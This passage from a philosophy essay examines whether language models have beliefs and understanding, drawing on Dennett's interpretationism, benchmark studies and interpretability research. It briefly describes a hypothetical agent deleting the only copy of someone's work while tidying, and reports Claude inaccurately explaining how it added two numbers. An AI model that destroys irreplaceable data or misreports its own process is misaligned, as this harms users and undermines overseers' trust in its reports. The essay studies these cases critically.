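Dennett answered the worry that this makes beliefs only a convenience for whoever is making the predictions in a 1991 paper, "Real Patterns", using the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of squares that are on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off comes on if exactly three are. All other squares are off. One group of five squares, called a glider, changes shape at each step and after four steps has its original shape again, one square further along a diagonal.

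Recording the state of every square on a 200 by 200 grid for 400 steps takes 16 million entries. Dennett called this complete record the bit map. If the grid contains only one glider, its starting position and direction are enough, since it will move 100 squares along the diagonal in 400 steps. (One could also store only the starting grid and apply the rules, but that means updating 40,000 squares 400 times.) Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map. The description can have exceptions, such as a glider breaking up when it hits something, as long as it is still more efficient than the bit map once they are listed.

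Dennett thought beliefs were patterns of this kind. If Ann needs cash and believes that the bank shuts at four, we can predict that she will leave the house in time, whereas a physicist tracking every particle in her body would need an astronomical amount of data to make the same prediction. Her belief is real, because someone who thinks she believes the bank shuts at six will make worse predictions. Dennett disagreed with Fodor that a belief has to be a sentence in the head, just as the glider can move south-east without any square in the grid containing an instruction to do so. He called this position mild realism.

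Some machines may satisfy Fodor's stricter theory as well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which are language models that keep plans and memories as notes in ordinary sentences, have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense. That is plausible only where the notes guide what the agent does.

### What a chatbot is doing when it answers

Van Dijk and colleagues defend the loosest version of interpretationism for language models. They argue that nobody can observe another person's understanding, so we attribute it because doing so is useful. The same can hold for a chatbot, since saying that it "knows" or "confuses" something helps us explain its errors and decide what to type next. For other tasks, such as landing a rover on Mars, a physical model is more useful. They also accept that scientists may have reason to avoid mental terms, since a scientific account of mental states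 has to fit with accounts from other fields.

Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that attributing understanding depends on its value to us and not on whether mental states are actual properties of the system. This gives up the part of Dennett's view that made beliefs more than a convenience. Predictive success is a better standard than value to us. They mention consolation as one kind of value, and a lonely user may be consoled by thinking that a chatbot cares about him. But if this belief doesn't help him predict what the chatbot will do, Dennett's criterion gives no reason to think that the chatbot cares.

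Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, applies that standard to ChatGPT. He asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, where the French novelist Balzac got married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to see the town where he married. The answers were all consistent with a wedding in Berdychiv. Frankish argues that we could have predicted them only by crediting ChatGPT with the belief that Balzac married there. From the design stance, we could predict that it would give a suitable reply, but not what the reply would be.

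Frankish attributes far fewer desires than beliefs to language models. A person who tells you where Balzac married normally wants to inform you. Under the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and Frankish sees no need that a language model would meet by informing anyone. He therefore attributes to it a single basic desire, to play the "chat game". A good move in this game is a reply that is informative, truthful, relevant and clear, unless the user has asked for something else, such as fiction. In his view, when ChatGPT produces the sentence about Berdychiv, it believes the sentence, believes that producing it is a good move, and wants to make good moves, but it isn't asserting anything or trying to inform anyone. He calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and almost no desires.

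Frankish argues that we would save no effort by instead interpreting the model as wanting to predict the next word, because we would then have to ascribe detailed beliefs about sequences of words to it before we could predict anything.

Frankish chose Balzac's wedding as his example because Dennett had used it. In Chekhov's play *Three Sisters*, a character reads in a newspaper that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. Dennett said he would bet in a quiz show that this was true, though without much conviction. He called such an attitude an opinion, and Frankish points out that someone can hold one without knowing who Balzac was. Frankish thinks the beliefs of language models are similar, since they guide only talk and require little comprehension. So on his interpretation, a machine can have millions of beliefs and understand rather little. According to Frankish, Dennett approved of the essay's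 general argument.

Frankish credits people with more desires than the chat game requires because their talk is tied to so much else that they do. This contrast with people is weaker for a system that also edits files and runs programs. If a system repairing software tries one fix, runs the tests, and tries another when they fail, we can predict much of what it does by attributing to it a desire to make the tests pass. Frankish could say that this desire only serves the chat game, but we would still be using it to predict the system's next step.

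Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, makes a weaker claim. A system has a *quasi-belief* that Balzac married in Berdychiv if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists define belief in the same words, but Chalmers is only defining a new term. Someone who agrees with Searle about the Chinese Room can accept that chatbots have quasi-beliefs and deny that they have real ones, and the definition leaves open whether they are conscious. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually determine whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. They must if they want to know whether machines understand anything, since otherwise they learn only that machines quasi-understand. Dennett would have said that once a system is shown to have a quasi-belief, there is no further question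 about whether it really believes.

### The network, the conversation or the character

If a chatbot has beliefs, it isn't obvious what has them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character. They compare it to an improvising actor because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. At each point, many characters fit what it has written so far, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on.

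In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot may say that it has thought of an animal and answer that the animal is small, furry and a common pet. Unless it has written its choice down in hidden notes, it may not have made one. If we rerun the last step from the same point, it may say "hamster" one time and "guinea pig" the next. The natural interpretation that it was thinking of a hamster is then a poor one.

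Shanahan also thinks the word "belief" applies most naturally to creatures whose behaviour changes with what they find out about the world. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he notes that a simple chatbot can't tell us whether a pot is full of water, since it has no way to look. He thinks we need less caution in using the word as developers give chatbots cameras and tools.

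Whether an interpreter finds understanding can depend on which system they interpret. Suppose a user asks a language model to play a six-year-old who can't do long division, and it plays the part well. The character doesn't understand long division, but the network can do it when asked to drop the part.

Chalmers thinks that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of one conversation, not to the abstract model or a particular piece of hardware. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that there is often no single thing we are talking to. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only the text of the conversation to connect them. The blog post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* defends Chalmers by comparing the chatbot to a website's shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even if no single machine holds it throughout. The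 comparison answers Birch's point about hardware, but it is less clear that a saved list is enough for a mind, and Birch doesn't think it is.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, go further than Chalmers and argue that the character itself plausibly has a mind. They begin with two people playing Dungeons & Dragons. Although we can predict much of the game from what the characters want, the players' minds explain everything the characters do more simply and robustly, so Keeling and Street don't count the characters as having minds of their own. They deny that a conversation with a chatbot reduces to its participants in this way. In their view, the character emerges as the user and the model each try to predict the other, and we need the character's beliefs to predict how the conversation will go. They leave open whether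 the character is conscious.

Keeling and Street's own reasoning about the game seems to count against them in some cases. Suppose a model plays a man who thinks the Earth is flat, and the user then asks it to stop pretending. Attributing the man's beliefs to the model predicts its replies only up to that point, while treating it as a player who knows the Earth is round predicts its replies before and after. Keeling and Street could answer that the model has only changed characters, from the flat-earther to the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to play by default. But the assistant's knowledge of the Earth's shape comes from the same weights that produced the flat-earther, which is a reason to treat the network as the player. If nobody changes the role during a conversation, the two interpretations may predict equally well, and then an interpretationist has no grounds for preferring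 either.

### Thermostats, rewordings and imitation

Many people think interpretationism implies that too many things have beliefs. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that the view attributes to artificial systems mental states they do not have. Even a thermostat seems to have beliefs on this view, because it acts as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees and believed the room was colder.

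Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple believer. But under his rule of parsimony, we shouldn't credit it with beliefs about rooms or temperatures, because it can't tell these from anything else that might trip its switch. At most, it believes that something is too much of something. That isn't enough for understanding heating, which would take many connected beliefs about boilers, windows and winter. It is even easier to deny understanding to LOOK-UP, the falling-object table, because we can predict its answers by reading the entries, without the intentional stance.

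This reply doesn't work for Blockhead, Block's giant table of conversations. Nobody could search it by hand, so the intentional stance would be the only practical way to predict the machine's output. Like defenders of an ability account, interpretationists must then either accept that Blockhead understands or add a condition about how it works inside.

Another objection is that language models change their answers too easily to have beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look at both a model's inner representations and its dispositions to act. According to Millière and Buckner, Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence of representations but think it debatable whether these are full beliefs, partly because outputs shift with the wording of the prompt.

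Chalmers replies that a core of consistency is enough. We can ascribe beliefs to a model where its answers are stable and not elsewhere. Some of the shifting may also come from looking for one set of beliefs in the model as a whole. A commenter on pauldfr's Substack suggests assigning beliefs to separate agents instead, roughly one for each conversation.

Both replies are reasonable, but by Dennett's criterion they work only if they describe the model's behaviour more briefly than a list of its answers would. If a model names Berdychiv under 19 wordings out of 20, we can describe its behaviour with one belief and one exception. If it names Berdychiv under 3 and various other towns under the rest, the list of exceptions is nearly as long as a list of its answers, and hardly any pattern remains that could count as the belief. Splitting the model into many agents has the same problem if each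 new agent explains only a few answers.

Another way to settle the matter would be to find a belief inside the network, but this has proved difficult. Millière and Buckner describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes that researchers had trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, so they had probably picked up something other than truth. An interpretationist doesn't need such probes to work, because on this view what makes something a belief is a pattern in behaviour.

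The hardest objection is that language models learned to write by imitating people who had beliefs, so their output will prompt readers to take the intentional stance whether or not it is warranted. Dennett warned about this in his essay on counterfeit people.

An interpretationist can reply that feeling drawn to the stance is no evidence that it works. Keeling and Street use the film *Cast Away*, in which Chuck, a man alone on an island, befriends a volleyball he names Wilson. Chuck can't help treating Wilson as a companion, but nobody needs to attribute beliefs to Wilson to predict where the ball will float. Attributing beliefs to a chatbot, however, does improve our predictions of its behavior.

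A critic can accept that and still say that we are predicting what an imagined person would have written, and that the beliefs belong to that person and not to the machine. That may be right about LaMDA's professed fear of being switched off. It is much less convincing when the belief is about something that wasn't in the training text. Suppose you tell a chatbot that the spare key is in the blue tin, and forty messages later it tells you to look there. Nobody who wrote its training text believed anything about your tin, so we predict the answer from what the system learned in the conversation.

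### How the stance could fail for a machine

Interpreters assign beliefs and desires together, so they can defend almost any interpretation after the fact by adjusting one or the other. If a chess program leaves its queen to be taken, an interpreter can say that it wanted to lose. A fair test therefore requires predictions. One forecaster could predict a system's responses from the beliefs she attributes to it, and another from some simpler rule about how the system works. The intentional stance fails the test if the simpler rule predicts as well or better.

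Interpreting BERT as understanding would have led to the wrong prediction on the test of reasoning about arguments. Someone who thought BERT was following the arguments would have expected it to cope without cues such as the word "not". Its score collapsed, which could have been predicted from knowing about the cues alone.

A researcher can also rerun a machine from exactly the same point, which nobody can do with a person. If a chatbot says it has thought of an animal but names a different one on each run, it had not thought of one. A belief should also affect more than the sentences that express it. Suppose a system has instructions to lose nothing important, says that a file contains the only copy of someone's work, and then deletes the file while tidying up. Either it lacks the belief or, as Frankish's analysis would suggest, the belief guides only what it says.

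An interpreter who attributes understanding to a system makes riskier predictions than one who attributes a single belief to it. Someone who says that a system understands a proof predicts that it will reject the proof if an essential assumption is removed, and that it can identify which step no longer follows. If it still accepts the proof, the better interpretation is that it has only learned the statements in the proof.

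## Whether machine competence survives unfamiliar cases

Nearly everyone in this debate expects understanding to be evident in how a system handles new cases, but they disagree about what a failure there would mean.

On an ability account, coping with new cases is part of understanding, so failing at them counts directly against understanding. On an inner-structure account, a failure is only a clue, because a system might have the right structure and not use it. An interpretationist expects a believer's errors to be consistent with one another. A child who thinks that whales are fish, for example, will also say that they breathe water. If a system's mistakes fit no set of beliefs, the interpretationist has a reason to stop crediting it with beliefs on the subject. Bender and Koller predicted that systems trained only on text would fail a sensitive enough test. Searle made no such prediction,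 since the man in his room could answer every question correctly. Dennett thought the machines of 2019 couldn't get beyond their databases, which implies that those machines, but not necessarily later ones, would have trouble with new cases.

### Defining a concept and using it

Exams designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why by treating someone's interpretation of a concept as a function f. It assigns 1 to whatever the person counts as a correct use of the concept and 0 to everything else. One function, f\*, is the right one. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables has a wrong f, but it is wrong in a predictable way, and a question or two will expose it. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S such that, for every interpretation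 f that a human being might have,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

A good exam can test whether people understand a concept with only a few questions, chosen so that anyone who misunderstands it in one of the ways humans do will get at least one wrong. If a machine can misunderstand the concept in ways that no human does, it can answer every question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of that name.

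"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models (Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by classifying examples, producing new ones and editing existing ones. The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

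The score of 0.55 is twice the models' error rate, which was doubled so that guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would score 1. The models therefore misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, which is still a lot for concepts they could define. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme that fitted it, and then correctly said that its words didn't rhyme. It is hard to name one belief about rhyme that explains all three answers.

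The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. This is often false of students, who may recite the definition of the sunk cost fallacy but fail to notice it when a friend sits through a bad film because he paid for the ticket. A definition is a poor test of understanding for anyone who could have memorised it, and language models have read a great many definitions. Some of the marking was also open to dispute. The examples of psychological biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a model was marked wrong if it disagreed with an expert's label. So the study is good evidence that a model's ability to define a concept is a poor guide to whether it can use it, but weaker evidence that the models' mistakes are unlike ours.

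### Right answers from unintended rules

A puzzle is harder to solve from memory when the solver has to work out the concept behind it. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with each pair showing a grid before and after some change. The solver has to infer the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has simpler puzzles in the same format, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside".

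Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the 480 ConceptARC puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. When the puzzle grids were written as tables of numbers, with each colour coded as a number, o3 solved 77%, Gemini 66% and Claude 60%. People who saw the puzzles as pictures solved 73%.

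The models also had to state the rule they had found. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the arbitrary number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This worked on the examples but produced the wrong grid on the test. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

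In a version of the test that let the models run Python code, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or unintended. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is less certain, because the researchers couldn't classify about a fifth of the rules that people gave with correct answers.

When the models saw pictures instead of text, the pattern reversed. o3 produced the right grid for only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%, while Gemini produced the right grid for 6% and stated the rule for 24%. "Competence" in the study's title means an underlying ability, as it does in linguistics. Accuracy overstated that ability for text and understated it for pictures.

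Beger and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with people. Only the models saw numbers, so only they could be misled by them, and nobody has tested whether people given the same tables would take similar shortcuts. An unintended rule also isn't a mistake in itself, since a few examples always fit many rules. On an ability account, it matters only if it leads to failures elsewhere. The study gives reason to expect such failures, because a rule about colour numbers stops working when someone renumbers the colours.

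### One rule, many uses

Three of the same researchers later tested newer models for such failures. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, took 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and tested five uses of each rule. The model had to

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it;
- make up a new pair that does;
- repair a pair that doesn't;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

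Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 84–89% of the puzzles in their ordinary form, while MiniMax M2.5 solved 73% and Kimi K2.5 solved 63%. MiniMax managed all five other uses on 21% of the puzzles, the lowest share, and Gemini managed them on 58%, the highest. On 50 new handmade puzzles, no model managed all five on more than 8%.

Part of the drop occurs because passing several tests is less likely than passing one. A system that had an 85% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests would pass all five only 0.85⁵ = 44% of the time. The real tests are related, and the models did better than this kind of calculation predicts. Comparing five different uses with five attempts at one use better isolates the effect of variety. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed in full, five different uses exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and five attempts at a single use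 did so in 20.2%. Variety exposed a few more failures, but repetition alone accounted for most of them. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in full on one run and 188 on the next, but only 146 on both.

This suggests that the main problem was unreliability more than an inability to put a known rule to a new use. The test also put each use of the rule in a new conversation, so a model that had written a correct program couldn't consult it when judging examples later and had to infer the rule again.

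One of the study's more striking findings is that when a model had written a correct program but given a wrong answer elsewhere, the program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The figure still rules out the possibility that the model had settled on a slightly different rule and was applying it consistently, which an interpretationist could easily have described as a false belief.

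Human performance on these tasks is also unknown. The team kept a handmade puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the ordinary way, and we can infer little from that about how many people would manage all five uses. The team also ran most models at low reasoning effort to save money, so the scores probably understate what the models could do.

The unreliability is easier to see in *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026). Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote software that generates puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, and checked 1,600 of the puzzles by hand. Each puzzle had three examples and ten test grids. The best of the eight language models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. At least one model solved all ten in 69% of the puzzles, so impossible puzzles don't explain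 most of the failures.

Across all the language models, accuracy averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC puzzles and 31% on the new ones. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so the models may have been trained on them. The new puzzles may also be harder. For example, many of the new counting puzzles put the answer in stripes on top of the original picture, while the old ones used separate bars. Without a human score on both sets, we can't tell how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

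Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the new puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58%, well ahead of every language model tested. The network had 18 million weights and could only do grid puzzles. If consistent success on new instances were enough for understanding, it would understand these rules better than Qwen does. Someone who holds an ability account might accept that, or might say that learning a rule from three examples shows more understanding than learning it from 24.

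### An accurate map and a lost taxi

Failures of this kind do not show what is inside a system, and the best-known example of a missing world model has turned out to be more complicated than it first seemed. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the same design as GPT-2 on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey was a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, and the networks learned to predict the next turn. The most accurate network, trained on random routes, chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But the street map implied by its routes looked very little like Manhattan and included streets that do not exist. When the researchers repeatedly forced it to take detours, its routes got much worse. They concluded that it had not come close to recovering the street map.

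Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a faithful map inside that network. They could read the taxi's position from the network's activity almost perfectly. When they replaced the recorded position with an intersection next to the destination, the network usually chose the turn that would have been right from there. As with the Othello network, this shows that the inner record guides what the network does.

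The impossible streets appeared when the network misidentified the taxi's current intersection. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions, and the signal for the true position gets weaker on a long route far from the destination. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest, and the network produces a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The test routes made this more likely because they typically began 32 moves from the destination, whereas training journeys began 9 moves away. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of routes with no impossible turns from 91.5% to 97.3%.

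A tourist with an accurate map who mistakes one corner for another will also try to turn where there is no road. Someone who holds an inner-structure account can therefore argue that the network had the right map but used it badly. On an ability account, the network still lacked robust understanding of how to get around Manhattan, because it reached its destination on only 63% of routes with forced detours.

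The original verdict may well be right about two of the taxi models, which were trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. In the new analysis, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position for only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other. Training a network only on efficient journeys does little to make it learn about the streets that such journeys avoid.

### Ellipses without forces

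The following year, Vafa and another group of colleagues asked whether a network could learn Newton's laws from planetary orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that learned to predict the paths of planets very accurately. The researchers then looked at how it extrapolated from a small amount of new data about forces. When they searched for a formula that summarised its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of force.

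Newton's law says that a planet's acceleration, a, points towards the Sun and shrinks with the square of the distance. Anyone who knows this law needs only the planet's last two positions to predict the next one:

r(next) ≈ 2 × r(now) − r(before) + a × Δt²

Here r is the position and Δt is the short time between observations. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the Sun. Johannes Kepler's older method needs more of the planet's history, because it fits an ellipse to the positions so far and continues along the curve.

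Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way positions were entered into the network. The earlier study had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones, and it never learned a good map of space. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added some noise during training. Their network then predicted orbits well, but by Kepler's method. When it was given the previous 100 positions, the dimensions of the ellipse could be read almost perfectly from its internal activity, and the force less accurately. When it was given only two positions, the reverse was true.

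The same kind of network can learn either method, depending on how much of the past it can see. Kepler's method gave better long-range predictions in these experiments because it was less sensitive to noise. But it should do worse on questions about what would happen if things were different, such as where the planet would go if a second star passed close to it. The path would no longer be an ellipse, but someone who knew about forces could add the star's pull to the calculation. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would handle such cases better. They limited the network to two positions because they already knew Newton's answer, so the experiment is poor evidence that a network would find the law by itself.

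The taxi and orbit results show that accurate prediction on familiar cases does not establish what a system has learned. But both networks were small, and each learned from one kind of data. A chatbot's training data includes many texts about Newton, so these results do not show that it would fail in the same way.

### Games without instructions

The strongest evidence for flexible competence comes from newer models' results on tests that the test designers expected to be difficult. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) introduced a set of interactive environments. A system has to explore each environment, infer the goal, work out how things behave and make a plan. People can solve all of the environments. The score reflects how efficiently a system acts compared with people, so a score of 60% does not mean it finished 60% of the environments.

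Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on ARC-AGI-3 at first, at 0.5%, according to a revised version of the launch paper. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% in early September. This rise took six months, on a test that rewards the kind of learning sceptics thought was missing.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software a model needs to receive observations, keep a record of what has happened and send back its moves. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, while the 99.9% came from one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The standard figure is the fair one for comparing Astra with other models, but the higher figure is just as valid as a measure of what the model and its harness can do together.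 Much of what the model lacked in the standard test seems to have been a good way to keep track of earlier events, which a person does with memory or a notepad.

Practice may account for some of the rise. According to the launch paper, developers' training data can come to target a benchmark directly, as happened with earlier versions. Keeping the test environments hidden stops a model from memorising solutions, but it doesn't stop a developer from training it on similar games. Someone who has played a hundred puzzle games also does better on the next one, and we don't usually say she fails to understand it. But her score is then weaker evidence of how she would cope with something that isn't a puzzle game.

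### Mathematics that nobody had written down

Research mathematics is a good source of unfamiliar cases, because a new result can't have been in the training data. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, says the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. The AI system Astra has since scored 97.6%, and it later solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

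The two scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch's page on the revised set, the update corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores a little, but they can't explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%. Experts had written and reviewed those problems, so the errors also show that human standards can be unreliable.

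In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, including work on famous subjects such as the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In those cases we can be very confident that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of a different theorem. The other manuscripts don't have Lean proofs, and OpenAI says that they could contain errors. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) discusses these results.

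The checked proofs are strong evidence against the claim that models can only repeat what they have read. On an ability account, proving new theorems is a central part of understanding mathematics, though not all of it. We can't learn from a collection of successes how often the model fails or whether it could find the gap in a bad proof. An inner-structure theorist will want to know how the model found the proofs, because a very long search with a reliable checker can succeed with little insight at each step. Dennett could have welcomed that description, since he thought natural selection had produced its best designs in much the same way.

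### Research without an answer to check

Models have done much worse when nobody can check the result automatically. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a further run on GPT-5.6 Sol for one of the papers. The papers' original authors judged the results.

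The agents did all the engineering without human help, which would have been remarkable a few years earlier. But they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. The further run turned out much the same.

Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training, which makes this a cleaner test than most, though a very small one. The judges had already answered the questions themselves, so they may have been hard on different approaches. Six days is a short time for research, although an agent can run far more experiments in a day than a person can. The result fits Dennett's complaint that machines lacked self-criticism, since open-ended research requires noticing when an experiment that worked perfectly has not answered the question. But two cases are too few to show that a lack of self-criticism caused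 the failure.

### Failures that passed and failures that recur

Low scores on particular tests have been the least durable evidence against machine understanding. *DiscoverPhysics* (May 2026), a benchmark of scientific thinking, reported first-attempt success rates of 0.9% for GPT-5.4 and 21.7% for its successor, GPT-5.5. Qwen3-32B got 10.5% of the grids right in the study by Mondorf and colleagues, while the newer and slightly smaller Qwen3.5-27B got 63%. In both cases, the next generation of models showed that the earlier score was not a limit on what such networks can do.

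But success on one test has been a poor guide to the next. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 53% on the first ARC test and 3% on the second, and they regarded the second score as little better than noise. Claude Opus 4.6 solved well over 80% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the PotARCin study but scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. A person who is good at one of these tests doesn't usually score close to zero on another. The pattern arises partly because benchmark designers look for problems that current models fail and drop the ones the models solve. A model that did well on a new kind of test on the first attempt, without months of further training, would be better evidence of flexible competence.

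Unreliability has lasted longer. In 2025, models that could define a concept often misapplied it. In 2026, GPT-5.4 passed many puzzles on one run and failed them on the next. The best open model in the November study rarely solved all ten grids that shared a rule. None of these studies included Astra, so the problem may already be smaller in the strongest systems. We also don't know how people would do, because nobody in these studies gave them a set of ten like this. They got 73% on the original ConceptARC, so they make mistakes too. If people who can state the rule nearly always get all ten right, Qwen's 23% would be good evidence that it understands these rules less well than they do. But much of Qwen's shortfall might be carelessness if people also get one or two wrong.

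## Whether machines grasp the reasons for what they do

According to Dennett, Gaudí differed from a termite largely because he knew his reasons and could change his building if someone showed him that one of them was bad. A test that only marks answers can miss this difference, because a system could solve all ten grids in a puzzle without any access to what makes its answers right.

Someone who asks "What was your reason?" may want a justification (what makes the answer right) or a cause (what led to the answer). The two often match when people understand what they are doing. Researchers can now check whether they match in language models.

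### How Claude said it added 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other finding its last digit. The second path relied on a memorised fact about numbers ending in 6 and 9. The model also used this fact in text that didn't mention addition, such as when predicting the year in a journal citation from the volume number.

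The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn at school. When the researchers traced the network for this conversation, they found the same parallel paths as before.

According to the researchers, the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Training adjusted the weights until the sums came out right, whatever method that produced. The model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, which usually describe carrying. To describe its own method, it would have had to inspect what it was doing and find words for something its training text rarely describes.

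So the model misreported the cause of its answer. Its justification was still valid, because carrying does show that 36 + 59 is 95. A teacher who adds 36 and 60 in her head and takes away 1 might also explain the sum to a child by carrying, and nobody would conclude that she doesn't understand addition. But she would know that she had used a different method. The model's answer is evidence that it lacked this knowledge about itself, at least for a sum that it answered in one word. This is a single example from a small model that newer ones have replaced.

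People also misreport the causes of what they do. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using common ideas about why people do things, without observing what happened in their own heads. Claude's explanation of its sum seems to have come about in much the same way.

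This comparison makes it unreasonable to require a machine to report every cause correctly before we say it understands anything, since no human could meet that standard. But it doesn't excuse every false report. A person who has just worked through a sum on paper can normally say which steps she took, even if she has no idea how "15" came to mind when she saw 6 and 9. A fair comparison would therefore separate the steps a system works through from the processes inside each step.

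### Planting a concept and asking whether the model notices

A model's description of its own thoughts is hard to check because nobody knows what the right description would be. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by inserting the thought himself. He recorded Claude's internal activity after the request "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average activity for similar requests about other words, and used the remainder as the pattern for bread. He then added a pattern like this to Claude's activity while asking it whether it detected an injected thought.

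When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept correctly on about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the publicly released models never falsely claimed to notice one in 100 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before it mentioned the concept, so it could not have detected the injection by reading its own words.

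Lindsey also tested two less interesting explanations. One was that injected concepts simply make the model say yes more often, but they had no such effect on unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The other was that the model claims to notice a thought because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When the instructions allowed it to talk about any concept after answering no, it still detected injections on 18% of 50 trials.

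Most trials failed. In one, Lindsey planted "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything, then remarked that the ocean remained calm. Even on successful trials, the model often added details about how the thought felt that the experiment could not confirm.

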